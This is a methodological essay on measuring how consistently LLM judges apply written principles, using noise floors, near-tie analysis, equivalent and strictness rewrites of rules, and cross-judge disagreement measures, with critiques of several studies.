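With five possible verdicts, the upper limits are slightly higher, because three runs can give three different answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded only 40 dilemmas for that reason, so the overall limit rises only to about 6%. Surface edits therefore flipped more verdicts than noise can explain for the four models combined and for each model except DeepSeek, whose flips could all be noise. Even the mildest edit, changing one trivial detail, flipped 6.9% of verdicts.

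The excess is small, about 1.5 to 5 percentage points overall, and some of it may be legitimate. One removed sentence gave the narrator's height, age and weight in a dilemma about body image, where those facts could well matter. But a tester who accepted the description "within the noise floor" would have missed that GPT-4.1, the steadiest of the four models, flipped at nearly three times the highest rate noise could produce for it.

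### Noisy cases and shared blame

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked whether a judge's inconsistency on the original post predicts flips. They ran 200 of the dilemmas 15 times on each model and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln 5

where p_k is the share of runs that gave verdict k. It is 0 when all the runs agree and 1 when they divide equally among the five verdicts. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek.

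The study calculated each dilemma's entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. Using run 1 for both could have created a correlation by chance, because an odd verdict in that run would have raised the entropy and also made the altered versions look like flips. With the split, the correlations between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the split-sample figures are safer. In the fitted models, the flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

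The authors interpret this as perturbations tipping ambiguous cases. However, a judge that splits 65–35 between two verdicts has an entropy of 0.4, and two of its runs on the same unaltered post would differ 45% of the time. Most of the flips at that level could therefore have happened without any perturbation. At an entropy of 0.05, noise alone would flip only about 3% of verdicts, so the 15–25% flip rate there is more surprising.

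This may be because the average includes the point-of-view edits, which seem to cause large shifts, and because the low temperature would make some close cases look settled. These models gave their verdict before their explanation, and a verdict with probability 0.80 at temperature 1 has probability 0.97 at 0.4. Fifteen runs at 0.4 would often all agree on such a case, even though its margin is modest.

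Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone flipped most often, at 54.0% and 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for blaming the narrator and 8.9% for blaming the other person. The ranking is more reliable than the exact rates, which conflict with other figures in the study. Blaming the other person made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so the four rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the study reports 12.4%. It also reports two different rates for blaming no one, 54.0% here and 30.2% elsewhere.

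In one of these dilemmas, a man questions his girlfriend's request for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine has often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, although the facts were the same and the remark was meant to help him. Across all the content edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, so many were more than small shifts between neighbouring verdicts.

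### Flips by the judge's own confidence

Entropy from a few runs is a crude estimate of the margin. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured it more directly in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by testing eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models chose the better of two answers to a question, and the researchers then added cues that shouldn't matter, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer.

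Six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same request again, so their flips were almost never noise. Close calls still flipped more often. Excluding two kinds of cue, 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a flip.

One test in the study added a note giving an assistant's identity, for example that it "identifies as Black". For seven of the eight models, these notes changed significantly more verdicts than repeating the request did. A control note saying "software engineer" had about the same effect, with a median excess of 4 verdicts in 100 compared with 3 for the identity notes. The models were reacting to the presence of a note, whatever it said. Without the control, their reaction could easily have been mistaken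 for prejudice. A sham edit provides the same control in a test of a principle set.

The two cues left out of those figures flipped even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and adding an invented citation to the better answer also flipped many confident verdicts. Some of these flips may not be mistakes, because the better answers differed from the worse ones mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite can damage, and some of the citations were implausible. But these flips deserve a closer look than the others, because a cue must have a large effect to overturn a confident verdict.

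Similarly, if changing Maya's job moves verdicts from 0.95 to 0.1, the tester should search the rules for something like the bookkeeper sentence.

### People near their own thresholds

People are inconsistent on hard cases too. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order each time. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

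In the larger study, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on questions where almost everyone agreed. On controversial questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual one, according to the abstract, but the figures for the four questions that met the study's definition of controversial imply 10–14%. Given how much the participants varied, two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would have differed about one time in five.

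Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the person's answers to the controversial questions. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, found average instability of 6–20% depending on the question, again with more on the harder ones. The weight people gave to each detail also drifted between sessions. Some participants came to rely on fewer details, which could mean that they had worked out what they thought or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from a record of choices. A language model that receives each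 request afresh keeps no memory of earlier ones, so unless the provider changes the model, variation in its verdicts is not a change of mind.

These results give testers a rough guide, though the participants had no written rules to apply, and good rules might have made them more consistent. If people serve as the reference for a principle set, each person should answer some cases twice, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than those people agree with themselves.

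### A split judge and a divided public

A nearly even split in answers can reflect disagreement among people rather than a single judge's near-tie. On one of the kidney questions, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Most of them had fairly settled views that conflicted with one another.

A judge's confidence does not show whether people agree. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) gave 32 open models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and measured the probability of each choice. People in an earlier survey strongly preferred to save the larger group but were much less certain about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions. Confidence varied more between models than between kinds of dilemma, with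 most Gemma models confident throughout and Llama models hesitant throughout.

Testers should therefore measure the two separately, using repeated runs or token scores for the judge and several independent readers for the people.

| | Readers agree | Readers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has a clear verdict | A flip here is strong evidence of a problem | The judge may be settling a question that the rules leave open |
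| Judge is nearly tied | The judge is unsure of something that readers find clear | The rules may need a decision from the drafters |

If all the readers say Maya's friend should keep quiet about the fainting but the judge is split 50–50, another judge might do better with the same text. A better judge won't help if the readers are split too.

### Excluding, separating and weighting

Suppose a test has 200 pairs. The probability of "keep" on the original is 0.95 for 150 of them and 0.55 for the other 50. Removing a comma lowers every margin by 0.4. Changing the person's job affects only ten of the 0.95 pairs, where a bad sentence in the rules lowers the margin by 4.4.

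| | Comma removed | Job changed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine flips among the 150 clear cases | 0 | 10 |
| Genuine flips among the 50 near-ties | 50 | 0 |
| Flip rate, all cases | 25% | 5% |
| Flip rate, near-ties excluded | 0% | 6.7% |
| Flip rate, weighted by margin | 3.6% | 6.4% |

The overall rate makes the comma look five times as harmful as the bad sentence. Excluding the near-ties corrects this, but the tester has to classify pairs by the original case alone. Also dropping pairs in which the altered version is near a tie would discard large effects, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.55. Lukassen and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they left out requests on which a model answered exactly 50–50. They note that this slightly understates the bias of two models, because a cue can push a verdict to 50–50. The tester should also classify cases with one set of runs and count flips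 with another, to avoid regression to the mean.

The main objection to excluding cases near the threshold is that it removes the cases where rules matter most. People consult written principles when they are unsure, not when deciding whether to keep a surprise party secret. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that answers to difficult questions reveal the most about where someone's decision boundary lies. A set of principles could pass a test on clear cases and still be useless for the questions its readers ask.

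A flip on a near-tie is poor evidence about the particular detail that changed, since adding a comma would have done the same. The tester can leave such flips out of the count of suspicious details and still examine how many near-ties there are and which words in the rules they depend on. If 40 of 50 near-ties involve "serious harm", the drafters have learned something valuable about the rules without counting any flips.

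Excluding near-ties is reasonable only if someone examines them separately, and a published flip rate that omits them doesn't show whether anyone did. Exclusion also hides large effects on near-ties, such as a job change that moves a case from 0.55 to 0.05, a far larger shift than a comma causes. The best default is to report near-ties and other cases separately, which avoids both problems but makes the table longer. For each group, the tester should give the number of cases, the excess flip rate and the average margin shift.

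Weighting each case by |2p − 1|, as in the last row of the table, avoids a sharp cutoff. The weight is 0.9 for a clear case and 0.1 for a near-tie. But the weights are based on estimates of p. A case with a true probability of one half should get a weight of zero, but it gets 0.375 on average with five runs and 0.18 with twenty. A single weighted figure also makes it harder to see which cases flipped.

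Whether to discount close calls also depends on how the verdicts are used. Lukassen and colleagues observe that flips in close calls may matter little when the verdicts only feed a ranking of AI systems, but that every flip matters when someone acts on a single verdict. Weighting flips by margin is a reasonable way to look for faults in the text of the principles, but a bad way to estimate how many people get inconsistent advice, because a person who asked about a near-tie is affected as much as anyone else.

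### Allowing an "undecided" verdict

Some cases have no clear answer under the rules, and forcing the judge to choose between two verdicts creates flips that a third verdict would avoid. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients might choose differently each time and still be following a consistent policy. The choice still matters to the patients, so a system that advises on such choices should disclose the indifference.

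Adding "undecided" to the list of answers may not be enough. In the Reddit study, the models could answer that they had too little information, but on unaltered posts they did so in only 2.0% of cases when the instructions were in the system prompt and 0.2% when they had to explain first. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and let the models respond freely, a classifier found no verdict in 21.0% of the responses. That figure is probably too high, because the classifier found no verdict about twice as often as human readers did, but the forced format clearly reduced abstentions.

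The tester can instead derive the verdict from repeated runs. With 20 runs, they could record "keep" for 15 or more "keep" answers, "tell" for 5 or fewer, and "undecided" for anything between. A case with a 0.55 probability of a "keep" answer would be recorded as undecided 94% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9 only 1% of the time. At 0.8 the figure is still 20%, so some fairly clear cases will be recorded as undecided.

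Adding a third verdict, "undecided", replaces one threshold with two, and cases near either can still flip. But these flips are less serious. If "undecided" covers true probabilities from 0.35 to 0.65, an edit has to shift the margin by more than 1.2 to turn "keep" into "tell". A comma that shifts it by 0.4 can at most turn "keep" into "undecided".

The undecided cases still need a verdict. Passing them to a second model takes little effort, and Lukassen and colleagues support doing this with uncertain verdicts, but the typed decision models and current language models they tested tended to flip on the same prompts, which limits how much a second model can help. A person can settle a case that matters, or the drafters can add a default, such as keeping the secret whenever the harm is in doubt. A default gives Maya's friend an answer, but it also moves the threshold, so the tester will need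 to look for new near-ties over what counts as doubt.

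## Rewording the principles while keeping the judge fixed

Suppose changing Maya's job moves the probability of "keep" from 0.9 to 0.1, which is far more than noise or a near-tie could produce. Either the rules require the difference or the judge has misapplied them, and rerunning the same request can't show which.

One way to narrow this down is to keep the judge and both cases fixed and change the rules. An equivalent rewrite alters the wording but not the meaning, so verdicts should stay the same. A strictness change deliberately makes the rules harsher or more lenient, so verdicts should move in a known direction. In the rule about confidences, replacing "unless silence would" with "except where staying silent would" is an equivalent rewrite. Replacing "serious harm" with "any harm" is a strictness change that should produce more "tell" verdicts.

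The tester needs to check both that verdicts hold when the rules are reworded and that they change when the rules' meaning changes. A judge that ignores the rules would pass the first test perfectly and fail the second, so stability alone proves little. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models kept 95–96% of their decisions when the moderation instructions became more or less detailed. The short version may have been enough for the models to apply the rules, or the instructions may have had little effect at any level of detail.

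| | Strictness change moves verdicts as expected | Strictness change has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalent rewrite changes nothing** | The judge follows the content of the rules, or misapplies them in the same way each time | The judge probably ignores the rules, so its flips are no evidence about them |
| **Equivalent rewrite changes verdicts** | The judge uses the rules but also reacts to phrasing | The judge reacts to phrasing and not to meaning, and the tester should replace it |

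An unchanged verdict counts against the judge only if the rewording should have changed it. A secret about a surprise party should stay secret under both a "serious harm" and an "any harm" standard, so the strictness test also needs some cases where the harm is real but not serious.

### Checking that a rewrite is equivalent

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both tests on judges that decide whether an AI agent behaved safely. Each judge received a record of the agent's actions and a policy with six criteria, such as not facilitating fraud, and answered "safe" or "unsafe". Another model rewrote the policy for each case. Three types of rewrite were supposed to preserve its meaning:

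- changing the syntax, for example from active to passive voice
- substituting synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"
- moving exceptions out of individual clauses and into a section at the front

Two more types were supposed to change the meaning slightly. One weakened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other described safe conduct before unsafe conduct.

Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six dimensions: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify themselves, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious a risk must be to count. They certified a rewrite only if all three agreed it preserved all six. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time, and the model regenerated the others until they passed.

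This standard is demanding, but it may not have caught every change. The annotators also found all six dimensions intact in 30% of the rewrites that were meant to change something. Either the model often failed to make the intended change, or the annotators missed it. If they missed it, they may also have missed accidental changes in the certified rewrites.

The paper's own example of a moved exception suggests that the rewordings could have changed what the principles mean. The original clause forbids sharing private information without verified authorization. The rewrite begins with a claim that isn't in the original, that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified authorization, and then makes sharing without it a violation. An agent could have permission to share a person's address and still break another rule by giving it to a stalker, and the rewrite makes that harder to see. The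 synonym example has a similar problem because it replaces "private information" with "confidential data", which isn't quite the same thing.

The rule about confidences is just as easy to change by accident. "Keep the secret unless silence would expose someone to serious harm" permits telling in that case, while "If silence would expose someone to serious harm, tell" requires it. A careful reader could give different verdicts under the two versions, and a tester who called them equivalent would blame the judge for the difference.

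Weng and colleagues reply that a policy is a decision rule, that the order of its clauses implies no priority, and that a judge should apply all of it. That is a good defence of moving an exception word for word, but it doesn't cover a rewrite that also adds a permission.

Testers can catch cruder errors with a script. For JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues checked automatically that paired instructions allowed the same answers, that no answer had opposite meanings in the two versions, that both versions used the task's vocabulary, and that they weren't nearly identical. They also had a model check the pairs, and it approved every one. They disregarded that result because the model had consulted the program that generated the pairs and the program's tests for equivalence. People who certify rewrites should therefore see only the two texts and not be told which changes the writer intended.

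### Results from five judges

Weng and colleagues ran each case three times with the original policy and once with each rewrite, all at temperature 0. They used 500 cases for GPT-5.4-mini and 200 to 245 for each of the others. The first four judges in the table are small, cheap models, and GPT-5.6-sol is much more capable. The middle columns give the excess flip rate in percentage points.

| Judge | Noise floor | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three | Flips from strict to lenient |
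|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Before the study, the researchers set 5 points as the smallest excess that would matter in practice. Only Gemini exceeded it across all three equivalent rewrites. The abstract reports excess flips of up to 9.1%, which is DeepSeek's result for moved exceptions, but Gemini's result for syntax was higher.

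When the researchers collected new data later, Gemini's excess fell from 10.4 points to 2.1 for syntax and from 7.6 to 3.2 overall. They note that the providers may have updated the models in between. The excess for moved exceptions persisted for both DeepSeek, at 9.5 points, and Haiku, at 5.7. The study's most repeatable effect therefore comes from moving exceptions, the rewrite least certain to preserve the meaning. Without that rewrite, DeepSeek shows no clear sensitivity to rewording, and Haiku is only modestly sensitive to syntax.

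The results also depend on the policy. On 150 cases with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess of the four small judges to the largest (6.1 points), while Haiku's fell to 0.5. A tester therefore can't rely on someone else's finding that a judge is insensitive to wording, and has to repeat the test with the principles being tested.

In another edit, which resembles a sham edit to the rules, the researchers added a version number, a review date and a log entry to the policy, none of which related to safety. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts changed. These rates include noise, but 35 of the 43 changes went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the official-looking additions may have made the policy seem stricter.

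### Bias in the excess

The excess figures have two opposing biases. The first comes from comparing each rewrite's single verdict with the majority of three original runs, while measuring the noise floor between single runs. A new run differs from a majority less often than from another single run, so this comparison understates the excess.

Given the models' noise floors, the average bias across cases for a harmless rewrite is at most 2.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.8 for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol's excess of −0.8 points is therefore as consistent with a slight sensitivity to rewording as with none. On one of the two sets of cases, GPT-5.4-mini's excess was −2.9 points (95% interval −5.0 to −0.7). Weng and colleagues attribute this to higher noise on those cases, but noise alone wouldn't make a properly matched excess negative.

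The paper's appendix includes a proof that the estimate is unbiased, but the proof doesn't match the paper's procedure. It defines a flip as a difference between two single runs, while the procedure compares a single run with a majority verdict. The appendix also defines the flip rate with a random seed shared by the two runs, but the noise floor with separate seeds. Under those definitions, a rewrite with no effect would never cause a flip, so the excess over the noise floor would be negative for any noisy judge.

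The second bias arises because the floor was measured only on the original policy, so any randomness that a rewrite adds gets counted as an effect. Haiku and Gemini had floors near zero, so their figures are the most likely to be too high. The JudgeSense design, which runs each wording twice, avoids both biases.

### Clear and ambiguous cases

Hard cases don't explain the effect of rewording. Weng and colleagues used cases that people had labelled twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. They called a case clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed. On the clear cases, the excess across equivalent rewrites was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini. The first three had almost the same excess on ambiguous cases (3.8, 4.0 and 3.3).

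This is less surprising than it sounds, because "ambiguous" here means that the right label depends on the standard, and a judge given only one policy may label such a case easily. To find out whether rewording mainly affects near-ties, the tester would have to sort cases by the judge's own verdict probability.

The paper also reports "unreasonable" flips, meaning flips on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. They made up 18–43% of all flips for the small judges and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol. Weng and colleagues take the 31% as evidence that even a frontier model fails the test, but it is a share of all flips, including those caused by noise. Two thirds of the labelled cases in that judge's test were clear, and three of the five rewrite types were supposed to be equivalent. If noise alone had caused the flips and spread them evenly across cases and rewrite types, 40% (3/5 × 2/3) would have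 counted as unreasonable. The 31% is therefore not evidence that the judge is sensitive to rewording.

Haiku's share of unreasonable flips was also 31%, but its noise floor was only 0.7%, so noise explains few of its flips. The same percentage therefore means different things for the two judges, yet it strongly affects the paper's overall score. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54 out of 1 and is labelled "Fragile", and the whole deduction comes from its share of unreasonable flips. The excess on clear cases is a much better measure because it subtracts the noise.

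### Different judges flip on different cases

Different small judges mostly flipped on different cases. For every pair of judges, less than 20% of the cases that flipped for at least one judge flipped for both, and for two pairs the overlap was less than 5%. Weng and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the judges, not the cases.

The overlap is close to the 8% or so that chance would produce if two judges each flipped on a random 15% of cases. This is mildly reassuring about the rewrites, because if one had badly distorted the policy, several judges should have changed their verdicts on the same case. But many of these flips were noise, which doesn't coincide between judges, so a real distortion in a few rewrites could easily go unnoticed.

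### What the strictness change shows

For the strictness test, the researchers wrote one version of the policy with phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and another with phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32–71% of verdicts. Of the 516 changes across the five judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the policy does affect these judges' verdicts.

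Judges may still ignore most of the written principles. The strict version also included an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient version included one to lean toward "safe". A judge could produce the whole result by following that one instruction and ignoring the six criteria. A tester who suspects a particular rule should change the strictness of that rule alone. In Maya's case, this means changing only the harm threshold.

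The table doesn't support Weng and colleagues' further claim that the judges respond about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes in the policy. Even for Gemini, the share of verdicts that changed under the strictness change was more than four times the excess for rewording. The claim fits the results for small changes in meaning better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" gave Haiku an excess of 4.9 points, less than the 6.4 for moving exceptions. So a judge may respond properly to a drastic change and still fail to distinguish a slight one from a rewording.

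A judge can score almost perfectly for direction and still change the wrong verdicts. On clear cases the human label was the same under both standards, yet the small judges changed 30–68% of those verdicts. The test had 150 clear cases and 50 ambiguous ones, so a judge that matched the human labels would have changed 50 verdicts. Haiku changed 64, but 47 of those were on clear cases. The policies were not identical to the labelling standards, which may explain some of the mismatch.

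To check for this, the tester needs to know the right verdict under each version. For content moderation, the test set in *FlexGuard* (2026) has separate labels for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. For a new principle set, a few people can label a small sample of cases under both versions.

The tester should also try both stricter and more lenient wordings, because a judge's habits may already match one of them. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small models to allow or remove 500 medical claims without a policy, then gave them a more permissive or more restrictive one. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 69.4% of its removals under the permissive policy, but only 10.2% of its approvals under the restrictive one.

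That contrast probably exaggerates the model's resistance. The study assumed that the restrictive policy should remove every approved claim, but the policy still permitted claims with mainstream scientific support. The study therefore counted correct decisions to keep those claims as failures to follow the policy. This is another reason to label the cases before changing the strictness.

### A second measurement of rewording

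Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects. They took the standard instructions for several scoring tasks, such as checking whether an answer is correct, and had a model write four rewordings of each. Five models then scored the same material under all five versions. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeating identical instructions at a temperature close to 0 gave a kappa of 0.89. The average across rewordings was 0.40, although the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere. Ten people working from the same rewordings reached 0.80.

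However, these rewordings were less equivalent than the certified ones. Three annotators rated the extent to which each pair of versions described the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. The largest drop in kappa, 0.70, came from instructions for rating a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10. One version listed factors including accuracy, depth and creativity, and another listed clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A judge that followed each version correctly would sometimes give a creative but confusing answer two different scores.

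The versions that asked whether an answer was supported by evidence stayed much closer in meaning, and kappa fell by only 0.20. But kappa fell by 0.41 for the versions that asked whether an answer was correct, which were also close in meaning, so differences in meaning don't fully explain the drops. Subasic and colleagues suggest that asking whether a reply is "clear and easy to comprehend" may set a higher bar than asking whether it is "understandable".

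Kappa can also make yes/no verdicts look less stable than they are. On the yes/no tasks, the verdict under the original wording matched the majority verdict across the five versions in 94.7% of cases, yet the average kappa for each task was between 0.26 and 0.39. This can happen when most verdicts are the same. If two wordings each produce 95% "yes" and agree on 93% of cases, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is 0.26. A tester who reports kappa should also report the rate of disagreement.

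*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a smaller test with two judges, ten questions and 20 runs per wording. The preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. But one of the two wordings added step-by-step instructions, which may have changed how the judges worked through the questions. Neither study varied how strict the instructions were, so a judge that scored well could have been following them closely or hardly using them.

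### Flips that survive rewording

In Maya's case, the tester writes several equivalent rewrites of the rules and runs the librarian and accountant versions under each. If the judge goes back to "keep" for the accountant under most of them, the flip isn't text-caused, since a faithful reader would reach the same verdict from any text with the same meaning. The judge was reacting to a phrase, so the drafters might adopt a wording that gives steadier verdicts, but they have no reason to change what the rule requires.

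If "tell" persists under every rewrite, the tester has learned less, because careful certification guarantees that any flaw in the content carries over. A good rewrite of the bookkeeper sentence might refer to "those who manage funds for others", and it would expose Maya's secret just as surely as the original. A rewrite that restored "keep" for a faithful reader would have changed the meaning and should have failed certification. Stability under rewording therefore can't show that the text is free of flaws.

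The flip would also persist if the rules were sound but the judge associated an accountant's fainting with risk to clients, because that association doesn't depend on how the rule is worded. The judge could still pass the strictness test by responding properly to "any harm" while treating accountants as a special case.

The rules may also leave the verdict open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines scoring guides that list several criteria without specifying which matters more when they conflict. It counts a verdict as supported only if every weighting that the guide permits would lead to it. If the rules required Maya's friend to consider both loyalty and safety, without ranking them, a judge might answer "tell" under every rewrite because it always puts safety first. The verdict would then be stable because of the judge's own ranking, which the rules don't supply.

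## Giving the same principles to several judges

A flip that survives every rewording could come from a flaw that all the rewordings preserve, or from an assumption that the judge brings to any text. The tester can separate these causes by giving the same text to other judges. If the bookkeeper sentence causes the flip, the other judges should also answer "tell" for Maya the accountant, but if the first judge just has odd ideas about accountants, they should answer "keep".

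### Text-caused, application-caused and text-silent flips

The bookkeeper sentence produces a text-caused flip, because anyone who follows the rules will treat the accountant differently. Suppose the drafters delete that sentence and define "serious harm" as death or injury. A judge that still answers "tell" because a tax return might contain errors has misapplied the rules, so the flip is application-caused.

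A third kind of flip is text-silent, meaning that the rules give no verdict on at least one version of the case and the judge supplies its own. Suppose the drafters delete the sentence but never define "serious harm". One judge counts a client's financial loss and flips, answering "tell" for the accountant. Another counts only injuries and answers "keep" for both versions. Neither contradicts the text. A more careful judge wouldn't help, because it would also have to choose. The drafters can decide whether financial loss counts, or knowingly leave the choice to whoever applies the rules.

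### Crossing cases, judges and runs

A crossed design gives both versions of the case to every judge and repeats each request. If some judges read only the librarian version and others only the accountant version, a difference between judges could look like an effect of the job.

Running each judge more than once also matters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which works out how large a test scored by several judges should be, points out that one run per judge isn't enough to calculate the test's noise floor.

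Suppose five judges read each version many times, and every judge answers "keep" for the librarian with a probability of about 0.9. Their answers for the accountant could follow several patterns.

| Probability of "keep" for the accountant, judges 1 to 5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | The text, or an assumption that all five judges share |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | The third judge's way of applying the rules |
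| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | Rules that leave the question open, which each judge settles in its own way |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | A near-tie for every judge, perhaps because the rules leave the question open |

If the tester pooled all the verdicts, the last two rows would look almost the same, with "keep" at 58% and 52%. The tester also needs the librarian version as a comparison. If the judges had divided the same way over the librarian, the rules might be unclear about fainting, but Maya's job would not explain the split.

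*Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that part of the error comes from the choice of judges, and that only adding more judges reduces it. If the average effect of a job change varies between judges with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over five judges has a standard error of at least about 9 points, however many cases and runs the tester adds.

The pattern in the third row occurs in practice. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply the same rules to Korean customer-support conversations. When the researchers repeated identical requests three times, five of the six models had a kappa of at least 0.85 with themselves. Agreement between models from different companies was lower, averaging 0.55 with the rules in Korean and 0.71 with the rules in English. When the models wrote a rationale first, those averages were 0.64 and 0.78.

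The models differed partly because some read more literally than others. In 36 cases, the customer only indirectly described a situation covered by an exception. The share of verdicts that matched the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across models. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal reading about 90% of the time, and two Gemini models about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most consistent model when cases were repeated, followed it in 78% of verdicts when the rules were in Korean and 65% when they were in English.

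### Splitting disagreement within and between judges

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) provides a measure, DELTA, that separates the last two rows of the table. The paper defines a policy's ambiguity as the amount of disagreement among readers about how it applies to a set of cases. For each case, each reader answers whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it.

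The second question helps detect when a rule is silent on a case. The paper's example is a classroom rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either, so a reader may answer "no" to both questions. DELTA scores a reader 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited", and 0.5 for giving the same answer to both questions.

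If x_k is reader k's score and x̄ is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

This is 0 when every reader gives the same definite answer and 1 when the average is one half. It splits exactly into two parts:

d = 4 × (average of x_k(1 − x_k)) + 4 × (variance of x_k)

The first part is disagreement within readers, and the second is disagreement between them. The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

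A tester who has repeated runs can use the same formula, letting x_k be judge k's probability of "keep". Half of the within-judge part is then the judges' average noise floor. The table applies the formula to four judges.

| Probability of "keep" for each judge | Disagreement | Within judges | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
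| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same total for different reasons. In one, each judge has a fairly settled reading but the readings conflict, while in the other no judge has a settled reading.

With few runs, the split makes judges look more different than they are. Four judges who all have a probability of 0.9 don't actually disagree, but with five runs each, the formula would give an average of 0.05 between judges and 0.29 within them. The published version asks each reader only once whether the policy permits something and once whether it prohibits it, so its within-reader part comes entirely from readers who give the same answer to both questions. It also can't distinguish a reader who answers no to both from one who answers yes to both. A tester should keep the raw answers, because two noes suggest a gap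 in the rules and two yeses suggest a contradiction.

DELTA can also miss an overfitted rule. If the bookkeeper sentence moves every judge from always "keep" to always "tell", disagreement is zero on both versions, even though the sentence is clear but wrong about Maya. The tester therefore needs to check each judge's shift as well as the disagreement between judges.

### How often models read the same rule differently

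He et al. had five open models judge whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from a constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. They measured disagreement on each conversation by the entropy of the verdicts, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did for repeated runs of one judge. With base-2 logarithms, a unanimous verdict scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72, and a 3–2 split scores 0.97.

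For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. The share was over 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Those counts don't subtract each model's own noise, which can break unanimity even when all five judges read a rule identically. If each judge gave the same verdict with probability 0.9, the five would fail to be unanimous 41% of the time. The 85% figure is well above that, but noise might account for much of the disagreement on a rule just over the halfway mark.

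The researchers then gave the models twelve methods for interpreting the rules, adapted from legal practice, including a narrow one that stays close to the wording and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. They tested these on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. On all five, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no method. Many methods reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

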